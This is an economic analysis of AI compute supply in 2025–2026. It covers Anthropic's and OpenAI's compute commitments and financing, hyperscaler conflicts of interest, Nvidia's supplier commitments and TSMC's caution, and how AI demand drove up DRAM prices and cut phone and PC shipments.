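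By late 2026 Anthropic had nearly caught up with OpenAI in compute spending. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In the third quarter Anthropic spent at an annual rate of almost $40 billion. OpenAI still plans a large expansion and has forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Its later supply includes a contract with Oracle and the Ohio campus whose lease Nvidia guarantees.

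### Landlord, investor and rival

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments reached $900.9 billion in November and run to 2045, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). At least $276 billion of that goes to three hyperscalers that also own shares in AI labs and sell competing AI models. The rents in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

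| Company | Minimum rent from Anthropic | Investment in labs | Own models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings reported in 2025 | Gemini |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $8 billion of loans to Anthropic that convert into shares, and an option to invest up to $5 billion more | Nova |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025 | MAI |

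If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it. Microsoft carries more of the construction risk, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

Anthropic's funding from cloud providers is linked to the compute it rents from them. Microsoft invested in Anthropic in the same deal in which Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon has also given Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets its targets for delivering compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

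In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity and a share of revenue, and in some cases consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend much of the money they raised on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned of three risks to competition: the deals could make compute and skilled engineers harder for other AI developers to get, make it costly for a lab to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

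Switching costs have since become less of a worry. OpenAI now rents from Microsoft's two main competitors. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and it rents from all three hyperscalers. The worry about investments returning to the investor as rent applies to only a small part of the current sums. Amazon's $8 billion investment would cover about 7% of the rent Anthropic has promised it, so the rest has to come from customers and other investors.

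These suppliers still have a conflict of interest. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it. They cannot outvote its founders, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the special shares held mainly by business partners carry almost no voting rights. The suppliers' power over Anthropic comes mostly from their ability to deliver compute late or give it to their own teams.

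A hyperscaler in all these roles also loses in more than one way if the lab fails. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a tenant that accounts for about 19% of its cloud division's $578 billion order backlog, and its Anthropic shares would fall in value. It would still have the data centres, which it could use itself or rent to others.

### Anthropic's own leases

Anthropic also wants to depend less on its competitors. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on its own property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

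Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how an early part of Anthropic's compute was financed. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A company created for the deal buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion are unprotected and are repaid last. They receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part.

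Lenders also provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres to house Anthropic's machines. Anthropic rents the data centres through a smaller company called Fluidstack, and Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Supporters of large buyers can point out that lenders supplied much of the money for these deals in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and that the money is paying for new machines and buildings. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the labs' compute in the near term. But only 13% of the TPU debt relies solely on Anthropic's credit and the value of the machines. For the rest, lenders wanted a promise from Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic rents more TPUs.

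### Rationing inside companies

Companies that own their chips also have to decide who gets them. Google said in February 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go that year to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including Anthropic and companies that use Google's Gemini models. The rest goes to the research lab Google DeepMind and to products such as search, advertising and YouTube. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and that DeepMind used roughly 40% of them. DeepMind cannot use the TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic, whose models compete with DeepMind's.

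Meta has to divide its GPUs between its AI lab and the systems that pick posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. Outside estimates from mid-2025 put the split at about even. The recommendation systems are hard to cut back because they earn money now, and Meta credited them with much of a 30% increase in the time people spent watching Instagram videos. Meta gave its AI lab priority late in 2025 and began renting compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

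OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025. In 2026 it closed Sora, its video generator. Generating video takes far more computation than generating text, so closing Sora freed chips for products that probably earned more per chip.

Anthropic faces a similar choice between using chips for research and for customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Its whole compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, so more than half of that quarter's compute went to other uses, mostly research and training. A lab can move chips from research to customers when demand jumps, but this delays its next model. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by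 October 2026 these disputes had become serious enough for executives to step in personally.

### Could two labs take most of the world's compute?

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year (4/3 ≈ 1.33) and doubles in about two and a half years. The table extends the calculation to year five and adds the share of each year's new compute that the labs would have to take.

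| Year | Labs' share of all compute | Labs' share of the compute added that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

According to Epoch AI, the labs' share of AI compute reaches roughly 80% after five years in this scenario, which it calls a naive illustration. Everyone else's compute still ends up 48 times as large, but it grows by only 28% in the fifth year, after more than doubling in each of the first three. The labs would be buying almost every new chip, which neither the hyperscalers nor their other customers are likely to accept.

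Small changes in the growth rates greatly change the labs' projected share. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year, less than the threefold it had assumed. If the labs still quadrupled their compute every year, they would need all of the world's compute in less than four years, so their growth would have to slow before then. If they only tripled it while the total grew 2.6-fold, their share would be about 41% after five years. The starting share matters less. If the labs started at 15%, the low end of Epoch AI's May estimate, and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would reach 63% after five years.

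It is unclear from the labs' growth in 2026 which case is closest. If both reach the 5–6 gigawatts that outsiders forecast, their combined power capacity will have grown to about 3 to 3.5 times its level a year earlier, and their computing capacity will have grown by more. Spending is a less reliable measure of growth because part of its increase in 2026 was higher rent.

The cost would probably end the quadrupling before the fifth year. The labs can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the compute it builds, but only until they use most of it. Epoch AI estimates that continuing to quadruple after that would require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year, even as chips deliver more computing per dollar. Doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would give $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth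 dramatically.

Long contracts would slow the labs as well, since other customers have already reserved much of the remaining compute. The labs would have to buy those customers out, as Anthropic in effect did with Colossus 1. If Google, Meta and SpaceX expand their own labs at the same pace, the compute available for growth runs out sooner and no two labs reach 80%.

### Too little or too much

For most of 2026, ordering too little compute looked like a costlier mistake than ordering too much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough, but the gap is wide. If Anthropic's short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute would have, buying late would have cost it $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of its revenue. That was probably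 still better than going without the compute, as its revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the quarter before.

A simple model shows how a lab might weigh reserving too little compute against reserving too much. The lab can reserve a unit now for $1 or buy it late for $2, so each unit it needs but hasn't reserved costs an extra $1. Each unit it reserves but doesn't need also costs $1, unless the lab can sublet it. Without subtenants, the two mistakes cost the same, so the lab should reserve up to the level that demand has a 50% chance of exceeding. If subtenants would pay 60 cents a unit, an unneeded unit costs only 40 cents, and the lab should reserve more, up to the level that demand has a 29% chance of exceeding. Reserving too much therefore looks less expensive in a shortage, when spare machines are easy to sublet.

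The model leaves out some factors that make over-ordering more dangerous. Subtenants are hardest to find when the lab needs them, because a fall in demand for AI would leave other labs with spare machines too. The contracts also last five or ten years, while a shortage may last one, so a lab that could survive a few quarters of high rents may not survive paying for a decade of compute it cannot use.

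Anthropic's figures show how large that second risk has become. It expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by more than half just to pay for compute, which it would easily do if growth continued at its recent pace. But by June its customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

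Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, that would cover about two years of compute at the average rate if Anthropic spent none of it on anything else. After that, the losses would fall on Broadcom, the hyperscalers and the lenders.

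Anthropic's most expensive contracts, with SpaceX, are also among the easiest to leave. Anthropic can give 90 days' notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March, so it could stop paying about $37 billion a year by the end of May. SpaceX can leave on the same terms. Most of the capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere arrives later (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026), and $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or can be ended early. If SpaceX wanted the chips back in spring 2027, Anthropic would be looking for short-term compute again.

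## Nvidia's advance orders for chip manufacturing

AI labs and hyperscalers mostly sign contracts for machines that haven't been made yet. For most AI compute, Nvidia orders the parts, buying wafers, memory, packaging and circuit boards from other companies. By October 2026 it had reportedly promised its suppliers $390 billion, more than three times its record sales for that quarter.

### From a customer's plan to a factory

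Large customers first tell Nvidia what they plan to install, then place purchase orders. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in August 2026. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that every major hyperscaler had ordered it by then and that Amazon had agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

Nvidia doesn't include every deal it announces in its sales forecasts. In September 2025 it presented a plan with OpenAI for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The two companies had signed only a letter of intent, and Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, left the plan out of the roughly $500 billion of sales that Nvidia then expected for 2025 and 2026, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*.

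Nvidia has to order memory, networking equipment and other parts more than a year ahead, so it bases many orders on forecasts. It often buys under prepaid contracts that it cannot cancel. Some contracts, however, let a supplier buy materials under criteria that Nvidia sets, and in certain cases Nvidia can cancel or reschedule until it places a firm order, sometimes at a cost.

Before building anything, the supplier has to judge whether Nvidia is exaggerating its forecast, since buyers have a reason to do so in a shortage. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast its sales for the whole of the following financial year. Huang said the company had never done this before and that suppliers had heard the same figures. That makes the forecast more believable, because inflating it to win capacity would also mislead shareholders.

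In November, Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese company that makes substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the machine. Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to finish the expansion in the third quarter of 2028.

### Firm orders and prepayments

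Suppose a packaging company would have to spend $500 million on a new production line, and Nvidia commits to buying $200 million of work a year for three years. After running costs, the company keeps $120 million a year, so it recovers $360 million of its investment even if demand collapses. Only the remaining $140 million depends on later orders.

Now suppose Nvidia also pays $150 million of its bill before the line opens. The supplier still has $140 million at risk after the third year, because the prepayment is an advance on money Nvidia already owed. But the supplier has to find only $350 million to build the line, and it keeps the $150 million if Nvidia runs into trouble. A prepayment therefore mainly helps suppliers that find it expensive to borrow, while their protection against weak demand comes from the firm order.

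Nvidia relies much more on firm orders than on prepayments. In October 2025 it had $50.3 billion of commitments and about $3.5 billion of prepaid supply and capacity agreements, down from $5 billion in January, according to the *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*. TSMC has little need for prepayments. Nvidia's prepayments to all its suppliers would have covered about 6% of TSMC's 2026 investment budget.

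In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia gave certain customers with good credit longer to pay for large orders, and its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. Customers owed Nvidia $63 billion at the end of that quarter. Nvidia itself finances the period between paying for parts and collecting payment for finished systems.

### From $50 billion to $390 billion

| Date | Supply commitments | What the figure includes | When the money is due |
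| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | Manufacturing, long-term supply and capacity | Nearly all by January 2027 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | Supply and capacity | Not given |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | Supply and capacity, mainly memory and manufacturing facilities | $267 billion by January 2029 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion (press reports) | Supply commitments | Not given |

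Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the $160 billion increase between April and July mainly to memory. The July figure leaves out $87 billion of other commitments, such as cloud services that Nvidia rents for its own research, future leases and investments in other companies. It also leaves out $56 billion of agreements to support cloud companies and data centre projects, and up to $108.5 billion of guarantees.

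The October figure is less certain. The headline of Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* describes the $390 billion as supply commitments, while Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives a total of $540 billion to suppliers and customers. The $150 billion difference is close to July's $143 billion of other commitments, excluding the guarantees, which fits Schilling's description.

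The totals also overstate how fast Nvidia's buying has grown, because the contracts became longer. In October 2025 the $50.3 billion covered about 15 months, or $40 billion a year. The $267 billion in the July figure covered two and a half years, or $107 billion a year. The total had grown more than fivefold, but the yearly amount had grown about 2.7-fold and quarterly revenue 1.7-fold. Rising memory prices account for some of the remaining gap between commitments and revenue, because they increase the commitments without adding chips.

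By a rough calculation, Nvidia could use all the parts it had committed in July to buy by January 2028 even if its sales stopped growing after January 2027, provided the parts suit the products customers want. Those commitments come to about $179 billion. On Nvidia's own forecasts for sales and profit margins, making everything it expects to sell by January 2028 would cost about $270 billion. The $111 billion in commitments that Nvidia apparently added by October may have used up much of this slack, depending on when they fall due.

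### The H20: what a cancelled market costs

Nvidia made the H20 chip for China, limiting its performance to comply with American export rules. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there. Demand fell, and Nvidia booked a $4.5 billion charge, about 10% of its revenue for the quarter, for unsold stock and purchases it had already agreed to make. The government granted some licences in August, but by the autumn they had led to only about $50 million of sales.

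Nvidia took this loss instead of its suppliers, at least to the extent that the charge covered purchase obligations. The episode partly repeated in 2026, when the US government allowed small sales of the H200 to China, the Chinese government restricted them, and Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge. Nvidia also regularly books smaller losses of this kind. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, it set aside $2.1 billion for excess stock and purchase obligations, when demand was the strongest in its history.

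The H20 was one product for one country, and customers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply. A general fall in AI demand would hit all its products together. If Nvidia wrote off 10% of $390 billion, it would lose $39 billion, about half of the $77.5 billion operating profit it reported for the October quarter. A smaller chip company could not survive that loss, which is a good argument for having Nvidia place the orders. But the fall in demand would also reduce Nvidia's profits and the value of the $99 billion it has invested in other companies, many of them in AI.

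### What TSMC still has to bet on

Nvidia does not disclose how much of its commitments goes to TSMC, but the contracts are short compared with the life of a fab. Only $12 billion of the July commitments falls due after January 2029. On TSMC's timetable, a fab approved in July 2026 would reach full output between mid-2029 and mid-2031, after nearly all of those commitments had ended. The commitments can support a packaging line or the conversion of older machinery, but TSMC builds new fabs largely at its own risk.

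On TSMC's earnings call in January 2026, Wei said that he too was nervous about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for the company. Over the previous months he had asked customers and cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and had checked the cloud companies' finances.

TSMC has good reason not to simply add up its customers' forecasts. If Nvidia, Google and Amazon each expect to supply Anthropic's next gigawatt, TSMC receives forecasts for three gigawatts when Anthropic wants only one. TSMC's checks help it catch this double counting, but it can't use them to determine demand in 2030.

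TSMC is cautious about expanding because building too much would leave it with half-empty fabs that cost tens of billions of dollars. If it builds too little, it still sells all its output at good prices, while cloud companies and their customers go without chips. A firm order covering 2030 would do much more to persuade TSMC to build than another optimistic forecast for 2027.

### Hyperscalers' own chips

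TSMC also makes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which need the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's GPUs. A hyperscaler that switches to its own chip can save a lot of money, but it still competes for the same manufacturing capacity.

Companies design their own chips to avoid paying much of Nvidia's gross profit. Nvidia expects about $40 billion in revenue for every gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. At the 72–73% gross margin it forecasts for its next financial year, about $11 billion of that would cover production and the other $29 billion would be gross profit. Companies with their own chips still have to pay for engineers, software and often a design partner such as Broadcom.

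Huang argues that many of these custom chips only do inference for one cloud or one service, while customers can use a GPU for any kind of AI work in any cloud. If one customer fails, another can take over its GPUs, which reassures lenders. Asked in December 2025 whether such chips were narrowing Nvidia's lead, Kress answered, "Absolutely not." Both were defending their own company's product, and the record since then is mixed. Lenders did finance Anthropic's TPUs, though Broadcom's promise backed most of the financing.

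Hyperscalers are Nvidia's largest customers and also its rivals for wafers. Amazon's order for 2 million GPUs strengthens Nvidia's case for more capacity at TSMC, but Amazon's own Trainium chips compete for that capacity. A wafer is better used for whichever chip, TPU or GPU, gets more computing out of the scarce parts, and public figures aren't enough to determine which one does.

### Smaller chip designers and smaller buyers

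Smaller chip designers lack Nvidia's leverage with manufacturers because they can't commit to buying as much. AMD, the second-largest seller of AI GPUs, had purchase commitments of $12.2 billion around the end of 2025, about a quarter of Nvidia's. A start-up designing its first AI chip can promise TSMC only a tiny fraction of AMD's total.

High margins also help Nvidia when suppliers raise prices. Nvidia spends about 25 cents of each dollar of sales on production, so a 20% rise in manufacturing costs would cut its margin from 75% to 70%. A designer that spends 50 cents would drop from 50% to 40%, and may not be able to raise its prices if customers can buy from Nvidia instead. Nvidia can outbid this designer for a packaging slot and still make a larger profit on the chip.

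Smaller designers can still get wafers from TSMC, which sells to hundreds of companies, if they plan early and accept modest volumes. They are much less likely to get capacity at short notice, or a line that a supplier reserves for them, as Kinsus is doing for Nvidia. They could turn to Samsung or Intel, which also make chips for other companies, but they would have to redesign their chips for those companies' processes.

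Companies that buy finished GPUs are in a somewhat better position. Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for 45% of Nvidia's data centre sales in the quarter to July 2026, up from 41% a year earlier. Nvidia has a motive to supply them because they are unlikely to design their own chips. However, some of them are neoclouds that rent their machines to hyperscalers, so hyperscalers end up using some of the GPUs counted in that 45%.

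### Did the orders add capacity?

Nvidia's advance orders seem to have affected who gets chips in 2027 more than how many are made. In August 2026, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in its next financial year, but it had enough supply for growth of only about 70%. By November it had apparently added $111 billion of supply commitments, yet it raised its growth forecast only to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. The extra five percentage points are worth about $21 billion of sales, and part of that may come from price increases. The comparison is imperfect because some of the new commitments are for later years.

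The evidence for later years is better, although it varies by component. Kinsus is expanding under an agreement with Nvidia, which will use the new capacity, so the order very probably caused at least some of the expansion. Nvidia also says its work with two packaging companies, Amkor and SPIL, is increasing their capacity, but without figures it is hard to know how much they would have built anyway.

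The case that Nvidia's orders added capacity is weakest for wafers. Google, Amazon, AMD and smartphone makers also want capacity in TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs, so TSMC would probably have built some of them without Nvidia. Nvidia mainly helped by making total demand look large and lasting enough for a nervous TSMC to build more, but nobody outside TSMC can say how much more.

Other chip designers will not have access to Kinsus's new substrate lines while Nvidia's orders fill them. If AI demand fell in 2028, just as the expansion finished, Nvidia would lose money on the parts it had promised to buy, and Kinsus would need other customers. Smaller designers could then buy substrates cheaply, much as startups got cheap GPUs in 2024.

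## The memory shortage: what AI demand did to prices for other buyers

Memory accounted for most of the jump in Nvidia's supply commitments between April and July 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's memory, and they also sell it to makers of phones, PCs and ordinary servers. By autumn 2026 memory cost more than four times as much as a year earlier, and phone and PC makers were selling far fewer devices.

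### Why AI chips compete with phones

DRAM is the working memory of a phone or computer. It holds the data in use and loses it when the power goes off, while flash memory stores data permanently. HBM is also DRAM, but its chips are stacked and linked by tiny vertical channels through the silicon (Burch, 2026, *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*).

Micron's head of operations said in May 2026 that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio grows with every generation (Otto, 2026, *Micron*).

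Suppose a manufacturer has 100 wafers, and each would yield 1,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. If it moves 10 wafers to HBM, it gives up 10,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM and gets at most about 3,300 gigabytes of HBM. Total output falls by almost 7%, and the supply for phones and PCs falls by 10%. If 20 of the wafers were already making HBM, moving another 10 would cut the supply of ordinary DRAM by 12.5%, because they would come out of the remaining 80.

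AI data centres also buy ordinary DRAM. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, rely heavily on conventional processors to coordinate the work. Servers used to have about one such processor for every four GPUs and are moving towards one for each GPU, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). At the end of 2025, cloud companies were already ordering memory for general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary DRAM grew even faster, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

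The prices suggest that HBM production is no longer the reason ordinary memory is scarce. In October, Counterpoint put ordinary DRAM at about $2 a gigabit and HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, at close to $4. Since HBM needs three times the wafer area per gigabit, a wafer of HBM4 would bring in about a third less revenue than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. A manufacturer going only by those prices would switch wafers back to ordinary memory. But HBM makers have contracts to honour and expect much higher HBM prices next year. TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will rise 121% in 2027, partly because more of it will be HBM4 (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*).

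### OpenAI's letters of intent

In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent for Samsung and SK Hynix to supply its Stargate data centre programme. The widely reported figure was 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Burch estimated that the two companies could make about 1.3 million a month between them in early 2026, and press reports put OpenAI's share at up to 40% of the world's DRAM.

Jie describes the 900,000 wafers as a production target, and OpenAI had not ordered them. A South Korean presidential adviser said at the time that the number referred to 2029. Sam Altman met executives of both groups again in the autumn of 2026, but nobody announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. On a smaller scale, Samsung reportedly supplies the HBM4 for OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño (TrendForce, 2026).

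The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* argues that even a non-binding signal of this size changed the manufacturers' priorities, and cites Micron's withdrawal from consumer memory as evidence. The letters probably encouraged sellers to hold out for higher prices. In mid-October, some traders were withholding stock and some module suppliers had stopped quoting prices. But Micron was not a party to the letters, and it had raised its prices by 30% in September, before OpenAI signed them.

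### Prices from late 2025 to late 2026

Large manufacturers and their customers negotiate most DRAM prices by contract, usually every quarter. TrendForce tracks these prices and repeatedly raised its forecasts for late 2025 and early 2026. It first expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. In late October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised that to 18–23% because cloud companies were ordering more for their servers. A month later the forecast was 45–50%, according to TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025* (2025). For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast from 55–60% to 90–95%.

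| Quarter | Latest forecast of the change in ordinary DRAM contract prices from the quarter before |
| --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +90–95% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | a further rise, no figure |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +13–18% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | +5–10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | +3–8% |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2027 | 0–5% each |

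The first two increases alone would make prices 2.8 to 2.9 times as high as in the third quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the average price of DRAM was about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. Quarterly industry revenue grew from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion over that year, according to TrendForce's figures for 2025 and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), while Counterpoint estimated that shipments rose only about 4%. The price of one common chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

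If the 2027 forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) are right, ordinary DRAM will cost 8% to 31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

### Long contracts and deposits

In 2026 large American cloud companies signed multi-year contracts that limit how far memory manufacturers can raise their prices. By the end of the year, such ceilings covered nearly half of the volume customers bought, according to Evertiq. After signing, the cloud companies ordered more server memory, and those orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

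Price ceilings slow the average increase but leave other customers exposed to larger ones. If a ceiling keeps the price of half of all memory from rising this quarter, and the average price rises 12%, the other half costs 24% more. Customers without a contract also have to compete for the remaining supply, much as startups do in the GPU rental market.

Micron has disclosed the most about its contracts. By the end of September it had signed 26 take-or-pay agreements, which run as late as 2031 and cover about $150 billion of future sales, according to Wallstreetcn. Customers had backed them with $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. Buyers had already committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and most of its negotiations were about 2028.

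Those deposits mainly make it expensive for customers to back out. Micron did not need them to pay for factories, since its free cash flow in the latest quarter alone was $33.2 billion, and it plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time.

Samsung has sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027. SK Hynix says its output through 2029 is effectively accounted for, but that includes volumes it is still negotiating. Its head of HBM sales said customers were asking for "more than twice the volume we can supply". That figure could include the kind of exaggeration and double counting that TSMC tries to catch in its customers' forecasts.

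Even the customers with the best contracts are paying much more. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected total capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If total spending in 2025 was 100, spending on everything except memory would be 105 in 2026 and 95 in 2027, so all the growth in 2027 would go to memory. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory revenue, so the split will probably be less extreme. Still, rising capital spending is clearly a poor guide to how much compute these companies are adding.

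### Phones, PCs and servers

Smartphone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, the largest drop that the market research firm IDC has recorded. Memory costs had risen about 350% in a year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The table gives IDC's December forecasts, as reported in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). The figures marked "about" are calculated from IDC's percentages, and the 2026 figure for cheap phones comes from an earlier forecast.

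| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | about 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Phones under $200 account for the entire decline IDC expects in the phone market. It forecasts 353 million fewer of them in 2027 than in 2025, while the market as a whole shrinks by 314 million. Part of that drop comes from phones that are still on sale but now cost more than $200.

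At 25 cents a gigabit, a typical price before the shortage, the memory in a phone with 8 gigabytes (64 gigabits) of DRAM cost $16. After a 350% increase, it costs $72. A manufacturer can absorb the extra $56 on a $1,000 phone, but not easily on one that used to sell for $150. So IDC expects shipments of Apple's phones to fall only 2.8% in 2027, against 15.8% for phones that use Google's Android software. Apple was also reported in November to be close to a multi-year DRAM contract with Samsung. Buyers in poorer countries, who mostly choose cheap Android phones, are worst affected.

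Phone makers' combined revenue has not fallen, and IDC expects it to rise 1.9% in 2027, to $650 billion, from far fewer phones. Profits are uneven, though, even within one company. Samsung made a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter while its mobile division made a loss.

PC shipments are heading for their lowest level since 2005, and IDC expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027. People who build their own computers also face steeply higher retail prices. A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about $675 in the United States in late November, according to Pritchard's *RAM Prices in 2027* (2026). Consumer memory was the only part of Micron's business whose shipments fell in one recent quarter, and Micron earned an 88% margin on it, according to *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* (Tom's Hardware).

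The effect on consoles and gaming graphics cards is harder to measure. Graphics cards use their own type of DRAM, which also became more expensive, so their makers face the same choice between raising prices and accepting lower margins.

The increase for smaller firms that buy their own servers is easier to estimate than to observe. DRAM made up nearly half the hardware cost of a non-AI server early in 2026, according to Burch. TrendForce's forecasts for the third and fourth quarters imply that memory became 24–36% more expensive in six months, which would add roughly 12–18% to the hardware cost of such a server. A cloud company with a price ceiling would pay less for the same machine.

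The shortage also helped Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, three much smaller manufacturers that make older types of memory. Their DRAM revenues rose 49% to 74% in a single quarter as the large manufacturers moved on to newer products.

### How much of the rise did AI cause?

IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity. TrendForce's figures similarly imply that nine large cloud companies account for about 45% of the world's spending on memory in 2026. Total DRAM shipments rose slightly while phone and PC shipments fell by about a fifth, so a good deal of memory must have gone to data centres instead.

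A moderate shift in demand can raise memory prices sharply. Every phone and PC needs memory, so manufacturers buy only slightly less when its price rises. With a constant price elasticity of 0.1, prices rise 4.5-fold if demand exceeds supply by only about 16% at the old price. With an elasticity of 0.2, the gap has to be 35%. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the elasticity, but an AI boom could produce either gap.

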